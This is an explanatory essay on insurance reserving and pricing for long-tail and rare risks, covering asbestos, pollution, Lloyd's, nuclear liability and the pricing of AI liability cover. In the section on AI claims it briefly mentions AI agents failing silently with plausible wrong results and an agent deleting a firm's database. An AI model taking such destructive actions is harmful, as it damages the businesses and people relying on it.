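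The safer method depends on whether the insurer has more reason to trust the early payments or its own forecast. Bornhuetter and Ferguson recommend starting from expected losses when data are thin, claims take a long time to emerge, or the type of insurance is new. They also advise insurers that can't forecast their losses accurately to choose a high figure, though not one so high that it gets them into trouble with the tax authorities.

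The chain ladder is safer when there are many ordinary claims and the forecast is out of date. Suppose the insurer had paid $320 million for 2025 instead of $110 million, through thousands of separate claims. The chain ladder would put the final cost at $800 million and the unpaid part at $480 million. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson estimate of the unpaid part would still be $240 million, because it depends only on the payment pattern and the old forecast.

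Both calculations also rely on the assumption that payments stop after three years. Actuaries relax it with a tail factor, which allows for payments beyond the last column. With a tail factor of 1.10, the chain-ladder reserve for the three years rises from $225 million to $307.5 million. A three-year triangle can't show whether 1.10 is right. Friedland notes that some malpractice and workers' compensation claims take more than fifteen years to settle, and asbestos claims can take much longer.

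### Asbestos

Mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos, usually appears 20 to 50 years after a person first breathes the fibres. Insurers sold liability policies to asbestos manufacturers in the 1940s and 1950s without charging for this risk. In 1973, in a case brought by the insulation worker Clarence Borel, a federal appeals court held that manufacturers were strictly liable for failing to warn such workers of the danger. Thousands of suits followed, and Johns-Manville, the largest American manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982.

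Courts then had to decide which policies should pay. Suppose a manufacturer bought a new policy every year, and a worker breathed its asbestos from 1955 to 1964 and fell ill in 1979. Three federal appeals courts would each have given a different answer.

| Decision | What brings a policy into play | Policies that respond |
|---|---|---|
| *Forty-Eight Insulations* (1980) | Exposure to the fibres | 1955 to 1964 |
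| *Keene* (1981) | Exposure, illness, or the time between them | 1955 to 1979 |
| *Eagle-Picher* (1982) | The illness becoming apparent | 1979 |

Under the *Keene* ruling, the manufacturer could also choose one of its 25 policies and ask that insurer to pay the whole claim, up to the policy limit. The insurer then had to recover what it could from the others. Actuaries find it very hard to set reserves for such claims, because each row of the loss triangle is an accident year and the courts disagreed about which year to use.

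Legal changes also make a triangle's growth factors less reliable. These factors measure how payments rise as claims get older, but a court ruling can raise payments for every accident year at once. If a ruling adds $100 million to the cost of each of the three years just after the insurer in the example sets its $225 million reserve, the shortfall is $300 million, more than the whole reserve. The insurer can't charge its past customers more, so it has to pay the shortfall out of its capital.

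Errors like this spread to newer policies too. In one of Bornhuetter and Ferguson's examples, an insurer growing by 30 per cent a year has $200,000 more in late claims than it expected. An older rule of thumb, based on last year's late claims, gives a reserve of $1.95 million. If the extra claims reflect a lasting change in how claims from older accident years develop, the insurer needs $3.04 million, because its newer and larger accident years have not yet reached the same age.

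The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method sets too small a reserve if the loss forecast leaves out the hazard. An underwriter in 1955 expected almost no losses from asbestos disease, so the method would have reserved almost nothing for them, even assuming that every claim was still to come. Insurers eventually had to stop using loss triangles for these claims and estimate how many people had been exposed, how many would fall ill and sue, and which policies would have to pay.

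Even so, the estimates kept rising. AM Best, a rating agency for insurers, raised its estimate of the final cost of asbestos to American insurers from $75 billion to $85 billion, as Insurance Insider's *AM Best* reported. By 2016 the industry had paid or reserved nearly that much and was incurring about $2.1 billion of new losses a year. AM Best said at the time that there was "no way of knowing where the end is" (Insurance Journal, 2016). Its latest estimate, in *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline*, is $100 billion, based on year-end 2024 accounts.

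AM Best calculates that insurers have now funded 97 per cent of their asbestos and pollution losses, which leaves a gap of about $4 billion. But asbestos losses rose 37 per cent in 2024, to $1.5 billion, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Asbestos losses hit five-year high with a surge to $1.5bn*. An AM Best analyst told the magazine that asbestos and pollution reserves would last about eight years at the current rate of payment. This figure is reserves divided by annual payments, and it gives little indication of when the claims will end.

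Outside estimates of insurers' asbestos reserves differ. AM Best puts them at $14.5 billion at the end of 2024, while S&P puts them at $12.4 billion, as reported in Risk & Insurance's *P&C Insurers Face Mounting Asbestos Claims Despite Shrinking Reserves* (2025).

### Lloyd's and Equitas

Asbestos claims did particular damage at Lloyd's of London, where wealthy individuals called Names backed policies with unlimited personal liability. Each Lloyd's syndicate traded for one year, and after about three years it normally closed its books by paying a later syndicate to take over its remaining claims. This price was in effect a reserve estimate, and if it was too low, the newer Names paid the difference. Somebody who joined in 1980 could therefore owe money on a policy written before the Second World War.

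By the early 1990s many Lloyd's Names were ruined or suing. FindLaw's *The Lloyd's Reconstruction And Renewal* (1998) describes how, in 1996, Lloyd's moved the liabilities from 1992 and earlier into a new reinsurer, Equitas, partly to end the litigation. Some of the policies dated from the early 1900s. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Equitas Transaction a Winner for All Parties* (2006), asbestos accounted for about 55 per cent of Equitas's reserves, and asbestos, pollution and other health hazards together for about 80 per cent.

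Equitas could still have run out of money, in which case policyholders could have pursued the Names again. In 2006 it agreed to hand nearly all its assets to a company in Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway group in return for $5.7 billion of cover on top of its existing reserves of $8.7 billion (PropertyCasualty360, *Berkshire to Reinsure 7B of Equitas*, 2006). So even ten years after the rescue, Equitas thought it worth buying protection against claims up to two-thirds above its reserves. The High Court did not approve the legal transfer of the Names' old policies until June 2009, according to Equitas's website.

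### Pollution, and the crisis of the 1980s

For pollution, the biggest change came in 1980, when Congress passed the Superfund law after chemical waste turned up under a neighbourhood at Love Canal in New York State. The law made site owners, and the firms that had produced or carried the waste, pay for cleaning it up. Courts applied it to dumping from decades earlier, whether or not the firm had been careless, and one firm could owe the whole bill.

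Suppose a factory legally sent drums of solvent to a landfill in 1962. In 1985 the government finds that the landfill is leaking and bills the factory, which looks for its 1962 insurance policy. In the paint-factory example, no law let the town recover its clean-up costs. Superfund made such costs recoverable, so this factory's insurer faces a claim 23 years after setting the premium. The insurer could dispute whether slow seepage was an accident, or whether a clean-up bill counted as damages, and many insurers did. AM Best now estimates that environmental claims will cost insurers $46 billion in total, up from its 2016 estimate of $42 billion.

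Between 1984 and 1986, American premiums for general liability insurance roughly tripled, and some towns, day-care centres and midwives could not find cover at all. Trout and colleagues say the market nearly collapsed, partly because legal doctrine changed in ways insurers had not predicted.

Falling interest rates were another cause. An insurer invests premiums until it has to pay claims, so it can charge less when interest rates are high. At 12 per cent interest, it needs $57 today to pay a claim of $100 in five years; at 7 per cent, it needs $71, a quarter more. If the claim is due in fifteen years, the same fall in rates doubles the amount needed, from $18 to $36. Rates fell by about that much between 1984 and 1986. This would have made late claims much more expensive to insure even if the courts had changed nothing, though it can't easily explain why some buyers couldn't find cover at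 any price.

Inadequate reserves probably made the shortage worse. When an insurer has to add to its reserves for policies it sold in the 1950s, it has less capital to support new ones. This could raise premiums even for a day-care centre with no connection to asbestos.

Insurers responded by narrowing their policies so that they would have less to estimate. In 1970 they had begun to exclude pollution unless it was "sudden and accidental", but some courts read "sudden" to mean unexpected, so years of slow leakage could still qualify. In 1986 insurers dropped the exception from the industry's standard policy, which then excluded nearly all pollution. Some firms bought separate pollution cover, and others went without. The broader exclusion protected insurers' reserves but left more clean-up costs with polluters that might not be able to pay them.

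The other response was the claims-made policy, which covers claims made during the policy year, even if the harm happened earlier. Suppose a faulty ladder injures someone in 2028, and the person sues in 2035. The 2028 insurer pays under a traditional "occurrence" policy, while the 2035 insurer pays under a claims-made policy, provided the harm happened after a start date named in the policy. At the end of 2035, the claims-made insurer knows about every claim it will have to pay for the year and only has to estimate their cost. Friedland's malpractice figures, with 93 per cent of the cost in IBNR, are for occurrence policies.

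Malpractice insurers began switching to claims-made cover in the 1970s, and a standard version for general liability followed in 1986. Most buyers of general liability cover kept the occurrence type, probably because claims-made cover leaves them with more risk. The policyholder bears the risk of a new legal ruling, since the insurer can raise the price or refuse to renew as soon as the ruling appears. If the firm closes before a claim arrives, no policy may cover it unless the firm paid extra for cover that continues after its last policy ends.

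### How long will AI claims take?

An insurer reserving for AI claims has very little history to use. Suits over AI can take years, and courts are still deciding basic questions, such as when software counts as a defective product. One ruling could change what many policyholders owe. Under these conditions, Bornhuetter and Ferguson would start from a forecast and ignore the early payments.

But the insurer still needs to know how quickly claims emerge, and it would have to borrow that pattern from another kind of insurance. Suppose it expects $8 million of AI claims from its first year of business. If those claims develop like car damage claims, with about 91 per cent paid in the first year, it needs a reserve of about $0.7 million. If they develop like medical malpractice claims, with 1 per cent paid, it needs $7.9 million.

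Trout and colleagues argue that AI losses should emerge sooner than those from "classic long-tail exposures like toxic torts". They reason that firms rebuild large parts of their AI systems every few months, so hidden faults have less time to build up.

They are right that replacement can limit harm. Suppose a fault injures one person a month and nobody notices for five years. A product used for all five years will injure 60 people, while a model withdrawn after eight months will injure eight. Eight months is roughly how long Trout and colleagues think the industry takes to develop an AI system, deploy it and learn from the results.

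Replacing the model leaves fewer claims to reserve for, but it doesn't make those eight claims arrive any sooner. An accident-year triangle measures the time from the harm to the insurer's payment. If the victims take five years to discover the harm and another three to win their cases, the insurer pays eight years after the injury, however long the model was in use.

Other parts of the same report suggest that this interval could be long. Trout and colleagues note that AI agents often fail silently, producing plausible but wrong results instead of crashing. They also say that lawsuits often end months or years after an incident, and that useful claims data can take a year or more to reach underwriters. A faulty model's work can also stay in use after the model is replaced. For example, code written by a coding assistant may keep miscalculating pensions after the company has switched to another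 assistant.

Replacing a model helps less if the new one has the same fault, and Trout and colleagues themselves list weaknesses that might affect all AI agents at once. A provider's update also does not reach every downloaded copy of a model. Replacement can delay a claim too, because investigators may want to rerun the original instructions on a model that the provider has since withdrawn.

Frequent model releases also make reserves harder to estimate, because the chain ladder method works only if old claims are a good guide to new ones. If a new model came out every eight months, an insurer that waited three years to fill in the first row of its triangle would by then be covering the fifth generation of models. It might still learn something about how long courts take, but much less about how often or how badly the current model fails.

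AI losses will not necessarily surface as slowly as asbestos claims did. Many are noticed quickly, such as when an agent deletes a firm's database. For most claims, the delay will probably be closer to that of malpractice, at worst, than to that of mesothelioma. But the evidence for a short delay is weak, and an insurer that assumed one would be recording profits before later claims could arrive.

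For now, many AI claims will fall under policies that neither name nor exclude AI, and insurers will record them with their other claims. This can distort the reserve even when the AI claims are fairly ordinary. Suppose a liability insurer's total payments eventually reach 1.5 times first-year payments for its usual claims, and 4 times for its AI claims. When AI makes up 2 per cent of first-year payments, the combined factor is 1.55. If AI's share rises to 10 per cent, the correct factor is 1.75, and an insurer still using 1.55 will set aside 27 per cent too little for unpaid claims.

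American insurers have little room to set reserves too low. S&P Global (2026) reports that claims in "other liability", which includes general liability, amounted to 68 per cent of premiums in 2025, the highest share for 21 years. It finds comparisons with the early 2000s alarming, because insurers then had to add large sums to old reserves, often for asbestos and pollution.

Separate AI policies would at least let insurers track AI claims in a separate loss triangle. Insurers could also write those policies on a claims-made basis, as they commonly do for cyber and professional liability, to avoid guessing how many people will sue later. A start-up that sells a medical chatbot in 2027 and closes in 2029 would have no cover for a claim by a patient who discovers the harm in 2031, unless it had paid for an extension before it closed.

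## Nuclear liability: pricing an accident seldom observed

Experience rating and loss triangles both need a steady supply of past claims. Insurers have sometimes had to set prices without one, and in those cases they have usually sent an engineer to inspect the machine.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut in 1866 and sold inspections and insurance together. Its inspectors looked for corroded plates and jammed safety valves, and the company could refuse cover until the owner fixed them. The premium paid for the inspections as well as claims. Annual inspections suited corrosion, which is visible and develops slowly. Boilers exploded often enough for the company to find out whether its inspections worked.

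Nuclear insurers took the same approach in the 1950s but had no such explosions to learn from. Since then, only one accident at an American power reactor, at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, has led to large public claims.

### The bargain of 1957

American utilities were reluctant to build reactors without insurance, and private insurers would offer no more than $60 million of cover. Congress resolved this with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981), the government promised another $500 million and capped total liability at the resulting $560 million, beyond which nobody could sue the reactor's owner. Lawmakers chose a sum the federal budget could absorb, apparently confident that no accident would cost that much.

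The insurers formed pools, in which each company takes a small share of the risk from every reactor, so that a disaster would not hurt any one insurer much. About 60 companies belong to today's pool, American Nuclear Insurers, and about half of its capacity comes from abroad, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, an industry account. In *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981) calculated that an accident that used up all the pool's liability and property cover would have cost American insurers $230 million after reinsurance, about 4 per cent of a year's profits at the companies examined.

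All other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so insurers do not have to worry about silent cover, where a policy pays for a risk that it neither names nor excludes.

The law also settled who pays. If a supplier's faulty valve sticks and radiation escapes from a reactor, the neighbours in most countries with nuclear power can claim only from the reactor's operator, a rule lawyers call channelling. They do not have to prove that the operator was careless. American state laws do not allow full channelling, so neighbours there may sue the supplier too, but the operator's cover pays either way. An insurer can therefore set a price by studying one firm per site, without guessing how a court would divide the blame among dozens of suppliers.

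Channelling liability to the operator gives suppliers, such as valve makers, less reason to be careful. The World Nuclear Association replies that an operator spends years overseeing construction and monitors everything afterwards, so it is well placed to catch defective parts. India passed a law in 2010 that let operators recover money from suppliers, but repealed it in December 2025.

Most of these regimes also limit how long victims have to claim. The older international treaties generally allow ten years, and some newer ones allow 30 for injury and death. The World Nuclear Association calls the 30-year period commercially uninsurable, which is not surprising given that insurers faced asbestos claims decades after selling the policies.

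### Who would pay today

Congress has since moved most of the cost from taxpayers to reactor operators. The current figures come mainly from the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum | When they pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tier | American Nuclear Insurers | $500m per site | From premiums collected in advance |
| Second tier | Operators of all 95 participating reactors | $158m per reactor, or $15.0bn | After the accident, in yearly instalments |
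| Surcharge on the second tier | The same operators | 5% more, or $0.75bn | After the accident |
| Anything above about $16.3bn | Congress decides | No set amount | After the accident |

Older accounts put the second tier at about $13 billion. The first tier rose from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. Consumer prices have risen more than elevenfold since 1957, so the original $60 million would be nearly $700 million today, and the first tier has shrunk in real terms. It is a single lifetime limit for each site and does not reset every year, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*.

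The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the second tier as industry self-insurance. Nobody pays for it until an accident uses up the first tier, and then every reactor owes the same amount, however well it is run. The largest part of the American scheme therefore charges no premium in advance and cannot reward a safer plant, though it does give each utility a reason to worry about safety at the others' plants. Collecting the money would also take more than six years, since each reactor would owe $158 million and the World Nuclear Association puts the yearly instalment at $24.7 million.

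### What an underwriter looks at

The first tier does have a price. In 1981 the liability premium for a power reactor ranged from $273,000 to $750,000 a year. Chernick and colleagues report that most of the variation came from the reactor's size, the number of people nearby, and the value of nearby property. An insurer can use these factors to estimate how bad an accident could be, but not how likely it is.

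To estimate the likelihood of an accident, the pool's engineers inspect each site and work out an engineering rating factor, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. This is schedule rating, as for a factory's saws and exits. Trout cites evidence that the factor moves in line with the NRC's reports on plants and with the industry's private safety index. This suggests that different inspectors see the same problems, but there have been too few meltdowns to check whether a plant with a bad score is, say, twice as likely to have one.

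The pool also had a slow form of experience rating for the whole industry. After ten years, it refunded any money it had set aside from premiums for losses but had not needed. In 1981, Chernick and colleagues thought this refund was worth little. At the interest rates of the time, a dollar due in ten years was worth 34 cents. Even if the chance of a major accident was only one in 500 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), they put the chance of ten years without one at 8 per cent, though the next ten years did pass without one.

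Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that scarce claims data push insurers to model how accidents happen and monitor their policyholders closely. The nuclear insurance pool has no competitor for this cover, so it can share its inspection reports without a rival insurer copying its advice. The argument seems right for nuclear power, but without a competitor, it is also hard to tell whether the pool's price is fair.

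### NEIL and INPO

At Three Mile Island, the reactor lost its supply of cooling water, a relief valve stuck open, and part of the core melted. Little radiation escaped. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and some families later returned what they had not spent. The insurance pools settled the main economic claims for $25 million. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, claims and legal costs had reached about $71 million.

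The owner lost far more than the neighbours did. Insurers paid the full $300 million of property cover, and clean-up estimates reached $1 billion. A utility with a broken reactor also has to replace the lost electricity, which cost about $6.6 million a week for a large plant at 1981 oil prices.

American utilities responded by setting up two bodies, one of which was Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL first covered the cost of replacement power, up to $156 million per reactor after a 26-week wait, and could charge members up to five times their annual premium after an accident. It now also covers property damage and decontamination. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of this cover at each site, and only NEIL sells it.

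The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects plants, accredits training and passes on lessons from near misses. Membership is a condition of NEIL's insurance, so a utility that lost its membership could find it hard to keep running its reactors. According to Trout (2024), after one utility ignored warnings, INPO took them to the utility's board and to the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

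Plants became more reliable. *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992) records that the industry set a goal of no more than three unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor in 1985, and that the average had fallen to about 1.6 by 1990. Taylor, the NRC's executive director for operations, thought regulation was a major reason for safer operation. The memo does not mention insurers, and Taylor said nobody could measure how much credit belonged to the NRC, INPO or individual utilities.

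Utilities might have improved their plants without any of this. *Coping with nuclear power risks*, a journal article from the utilities' own research institute, argues that a firm protecting the public from an accident also protects its own reactor, so studies that count only the public benefits undervalue safety spending. This argument suited an industry that wanted more lenient regulators, but the cost of Three Mile Island supports it.

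### Did insurers know the odds?

In 1975 the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Insurers' premiums implied a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, and Trout (2025) says later data proved the insurers more accurate.

The figure of one in 400 comes from Chernick and colleagues, who worked backwards from premiums to probabilities. In simplified form, their method is

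*chance of a major accident = premium × share left for losses ÷ average cost of a major accident*

The average liability premium in 1981 was $380,000 per reactor, and expenses took about 30 per cent, leaving $266,000 to cover losses. If a major accident is assumed to cost the pool between $25 million and its limit of $160 million, with an average of $73 million to $93 million, the premium implies an annual chance of such an accident of between one in 350 and one in 270 per reactor. After adjustments for interest and refunds, and with property insurance also considered, the final estimate was roughly one in 400, with extremes of one in 200 and one in 750.

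The insurers set these premiums after Three Mile Island, and the $25 million also comes from the settlement of that accident. A price from 1981 therefore isn't evidence that anyone expected the accident.

Wood reports earlier prices, which Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, presented at a 1973 licensing hearing for Three Mile Island. The pool sold its $95 million of cover in layers, and Denenberg assumed that 58 per cent of each premium was available for losses. For the top layer, that left $580 a year for each $1 million of cover, so the insurers would break even if they had to pay the whole million once in about 1,700 years. The last column below shows the break-even interval for each layer, calculated the same way.

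| Layer of loss | Yearly premium per $1m of cover | Implied chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| First $1m | $32,500 | 1 in 53 |
| $1m to $5m | $16,250 | 1 in 106 |
| $5m to $10m | $6,500 | 1 in 265 |
| $10m to $20m | $3,250 | 1 in 531 |
| $20m to $40m | $1,625 | 1 in 1,061 |
| $40m to $95m | $1,000 | 1 in 1,724 |

The $25 million settlement falls in the fifth layer, where the implied chance was about one in 1,060 per reactor-year. By early 1981, American light-water reactors, the standard commercial type, had run for 517 reactor-years and had one such accident. The insurers' implied rate was therefore about half the observed rate, while the government's *Reactor Safety Study* implied one accident of that size in 33,000 reactor-years. Wood concludes that the insurers estimated the risk much better than the government did, and that Congress was wrong to assume insurers exaggerated the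 danger.

But these prices don't look much like forecasts. The rates for the second to fifth layers are exactly a half, a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of the first. The rate for the top layer is a minimum charge, because, the pools' general manager said, no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million. Wood acknowledges that the insurers may never have thought the probability was one in 1,700. For the bottom layer, a chance of one in 53 would mean about ten claims of $1 million or more in 517 reactor-years, but there was only one, and all other reactor claims together had cost less than $350,000.

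The answer also depends heavily on the method. Premiums in the 1973 schedule total $250,000 for $95 million of cover. If 58 per cent of that was for losses, and a major accident cost $60 million on average (halfway between $25 million and the limit), the approach of Chernick and colleagues gives a probability of about one in 410. Denenberg got one in 1,700 from the same schedule.

One accident gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. If the true chance were one in 400 per reactor-year, the probability of at least one accident in 517 reactor-years would be 73 per cent. At one in 1,060 it would be 39 per cent, and at one in 20,000 it would be 2.6 per cent. Three Mile Island is therefore decent evidence against the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate of one in 20,000, but it hardly helps distinguish one in 400 from one in 1,060. A standard 95 per cent range for the true rate runs from about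 one in 93 to about one in 20,000.

Near misses offer more data. Analysts estimate the chance that each serious fault would have led to core damage, add up these chances, and divide by the number of reactor-years. A study that the NRC (1982) sent to its licensing boards used this method and got between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, or between one in 590 and one in 220. I doubt anyone will find better support for one in 400 from that period, but the estimate is not independent of Three Mile Island, one of three events that contributed heavily to it. INPO replied that the estimate was thirty times too high. An NRC (1983) letter points out that INPO had counted extra years of operation up to 1982 without counting the near misses in them, and had given credit for repairs made after the accident.

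Trout cites later data from Taylor's memo, which uses near misses to follow the trend in risk from 1969 to 1990. Taylor found that risk fell greatly after the 1970s but warned that its absolute level was very uncertain. Taylor never compares these results with insurers' figures, so the memo can't support the conclusion Trout draws from it.

American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another accident like it. At one accident per 400 reactor-years, there should have been about ten. Taylor's trend suggests that reactors became much safer, in which case the one-in-400 estimate may have been reasonable in 1981 but far too high later. If premiums followed the risk, they should then have dropped sharply.

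| | Yearly premium | Cover | Premium per $1m of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical reactor, 1973 | $250,000 | $95m | $2,630 |
| Average reactor, 1981 | $380,000 | $160m | $2,375 |
| Average single-reactor site, 2025 | $1.1m | $500m | $2,200 |

The price fell by about a sixth in 52 years. The three limits are worth broadly similar amounts after inflation, so the prices are fairly comparable, though refunds may have lowered the real price further. The premium seems mostly to pay insurers for keeping money available, and to follow the chance of an accident only loosely.

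Insurers were right to distrust the official estimate. Engineers had built it by listing the ways an accident could start, so any they missed made the total too low. The GAO, Congress's audit office, later advised the NRC not to rely mainly on such estimates, because there were so few real accidents to check them against. But an insurer that charges extra for every unfamiliar risk will seem to have foreseen whichever one causes a loss. The nuclear record shows that insurers can stay solvent and profitable when they set both the price and the limit of their coverage, but I don't think it shows that they knew how likely an accident was.

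### The losses above the limit

A reactor's insurance premium, like the paint factory's, does not reflect losses above the policy limit. Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call it a subsidy because of these losses. If an accident could cost more than the operators must pay, someone else bears the risk of the excess without being paid for it.

Estimates of the subsidy from capping reactor operators' liability differ widely. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year, extrapolating from insurers' premiums to much larger accidents. In 1998, Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected a conceptual error in that calculation, which reduced the figure to about $2.3 million. According to the World Nuclear Association, the Congressional Budget Office later used estimates from two government studies to conclude that the subsidy was probably less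 than 1 per cent of the cost of power from a new reactor.

A hypothetical accident shows why they disagree. Suppose it costs $100 billion, of which the two tiers pay about $16 billion. If the chance of such an accident is one in a million per reactor-year, the expected unpaid loss is $84,000 a year per reactor. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected unpaid loss is $8.4 million. No American accident has come near that size, so the choice between the two figures depends almost entirely on models.

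Insurers have suggested they could provide a further $10 billion to $15 billion of catastrophe cover for 0.1 to 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to the World Nuclear Association. A reactor producing 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year would therefore pay $8 million to $16 million annually, many times what its operator now pays for the first tier.

At the time of the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident, Japanese law made the plant's operator, Tepco, liable without limit but required only ¥120 billion of financial security. By late 2025, evacuees had received more than ¥11 trillion, over 90 times that amount. The government had to pay the ¥120 billion itself because private insurers' liability policies excluded earthquakes and tsunamis. In August 2011, the Japanese insurance pool announced that it would not renew Tepco's policy.

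A state-backed fund has paid most of the compensation, using government bonds and contributions from Tepco and other nuclear utilities. Japan's Board of Audit reported in 2022 that Tepco's repayments could take up to 42 years. Unlimited liability made little difference, because Tepco could not have paid the compensation alone and stayed in business. The compensation comes to roughly $70 billion at late-2025 exchange rates, so the American tiers would have covered less than a quarter of it.

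The World Nuclear Association blames much of the cost of the Fukushima accident on the Japanese government, which it says kept people away from areas that were already safe and compensated them generously. Even if that is true, an insurer has to price the risk of such decisions. The cost of a nuclear accident depends on what officials decide afterwards about evacuation and acceptable radiation doses, which an insurer can't learn by inspecting the plant.

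### Why reactors were easier to insure than they might have been

Nuclear insurers had few accidents to study, but most reactors were of the same broad type. Of the 79 commercial power reactors that had operated in the United States by 1981, 73 were light-water reactors, so a lesson from one often applied to the others. After Three Mile Island, for instance, the NRC ordered changes to the backup pumps that feed cooling water, and Taylor says the changes made the system 5 to 100 times more reliable.

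Slow change in reactors also helped insurers, though mostly later. In 1981 the average reactor was six or seven years old, and reactors above 1,000 megawatts, the largest, accounted for only about 50 of the 517 reactor-years. Chernick and colleagues warned that the record might be a poor guide to bigger or older plants. But by then American utilities had stopped ordering reactors, and the ones they had built or were still building ran for decades. An engineer who inspects a pump this year will probably find the same pump next year, but an insurer can't expect the same of an AI model that its provider replaces every few months.

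The law named one party to pay for accidents at each site, so insurers knew whom to inspect. That party also stood to lose a great deal of its own money. After Three Mile Island, the owner had a wrecked reactor and a clean-up bill of about $1 billion. An AI developer usually still has its model after the model harms third parties, so it has less of its own property at risk.

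## The mathematics of a premium for rare and correlated losses

The premium for a rare and very large loss, like the premium for a paint factory, consists of expected claims plus loadings for expenses, capital and uncertainty. Expected claims are the largest part for ordinary risks, and an insurer can estimate them from its own records. But it has almost no records of rare losses that hit many policies together, and the loadings for these can be several times the expected claims. The insurer can still calculate a price in steps, starting with how often losses happen and how large they are. The figures in the worked examples are invented.

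### Estimating a rate from no losses

Suppose an insurer has covered 50 AI systems for a year each, and none has caused a large loss. It has *n* = 50 exposure-years, where an exposure-year is one insured system in use for one year. Let *λ* (lambda) be the true number of large losses per exposure-year. If losses strike independently, the chance of seeing none is *e* to the power −*λn*. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *λn* is about 3, so

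*95 per cent upper bound on λ = 3 ÷ n*

For 50 exposure-years the bound is 3/50, or 0.06, which is about one loss every 17 exposure-years. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) describes it as very accurate when *n* is large. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise infer too much from a series of operations without a disaster.

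A premium should start from an average over all the plausible rates, not from the upper bound, which is the highest rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible. To take that average, the insurer needs a prior, a statement of how likely it thought each rate was before it saw any data. The Jeffreys prior, a conventional choice meant to carry little information, gives an average of 0.5 ÷ *n*, or 0.01. A flat prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, gives 1 ÷ *n*, or 0.02. If a large loss costs the insurer $100 million, its expected claims per system are $6 million a year on the upper bound, $2 million with the flat prior and $1 million with the Jeffreys prior.

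There is no good reason to prefer either of these two priors, but one gives twice the price of the other. With no losses on record, the data supply only the number *n*.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that using the bound as an estimate causes more trouble when a calculation combines several probabilities, because the pessimism compounds. Suppose a large loss requires an AI agent to make a serious error and a human reviewer to miss it, and the insurer has seen neither failure in 50 trials of each. The product of the two bounds is 0.0036, which is 36 times the 0.0001 obtained by multiplying the two Jeffreys averages.

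The assumption of independence is a bigger problem for AI. If all 50 systems run on the same underlying model, their clean record is decent evidence about mistakes in individual deployments. But for a fault in the model itself, the record is closer to one trial than 50, so the rule of three gives no useful bound.

Even when systems fail independently, it takes a long time to establish that a loss rate is low. An insurer needs 3,000 exposure-years without a loss to put the 95% upper bound on the annual loss rate at one in 1,000. American reactors have accumulated slightly more loss-free years than that since Three Mile Island, but it took them more than four decades.

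### Pricing a slice of the tail

The insurer also has to know how large a loss might be, including losses bigger than any it has seen. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, offers some help. One of its main results is that losses above a high enough threshold tend to follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distributions, whatever the smaller losses look like. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, survey this theory and its uses in insurance. The heavy-tailed members of the family behave, for very large losses, like the ordinary Pareto distribution:

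*chance that a loss above t also exceeds x = (t ÷ x)^α*

Here *t* is the threshold and *α* (alpha) is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. A loss twice as large is four times as rare when *α* is 2, but only twice as rare when *α* is 1.

An insurer can use this to price a layer that runs from a lower amount *A* to an upper amount *B*. It pays the first dollar of the layer whenever a loss exceeds *A*, the next dollar whenever a loss exceeds *A* plus one, and so on up to *B*. The expected cost of each dollar is therefore the yearly rate of losses that reach it, which is *λ* × (*t* ÷ *x*)^*α*, where *λ* is now the yearly rate of losses above the threshold. Adding up (integrating) from *A* to *B* gives

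*expected loss in the layer = λ × t^α × (A^(1−α) − B^(1−α)) ÷ (α − 1)*

When *α* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *λ* × *t* × ln(*B* ÷ *A*).

Suppose an insurer expects 0.1 losses a year above $10 million across its whole book, and sells a layer from $100 million to $1 billion. With an index of 2, the formula gives 0.1 × 10² × (1 ÷ 100 − 1 ÷ 1,000), or $0.09 million a year.

| Tail index | A loss reaches $100m | A loss exceeds $1bn | Expected loss in the layer, per year |
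|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year in 1,000 | 1 year in 100,000 | $0.09m |
| 1.5 | 1 year in 316 | 1 year in 10,000 | $0.43m |
| 1.1 | 1 year in 126 | 1 year in 1,585 | $1.63m |
| 0.7 | 1 year in 50 | 1 year in 251 | $6.62m |

All four rows assume the same number of losses above $10 million. Lowering the index from 2 to 1.1 raises the expected loss 18-fold. The insurer therefore needs a good estimate of the index but has only a handful of claims to base it on.

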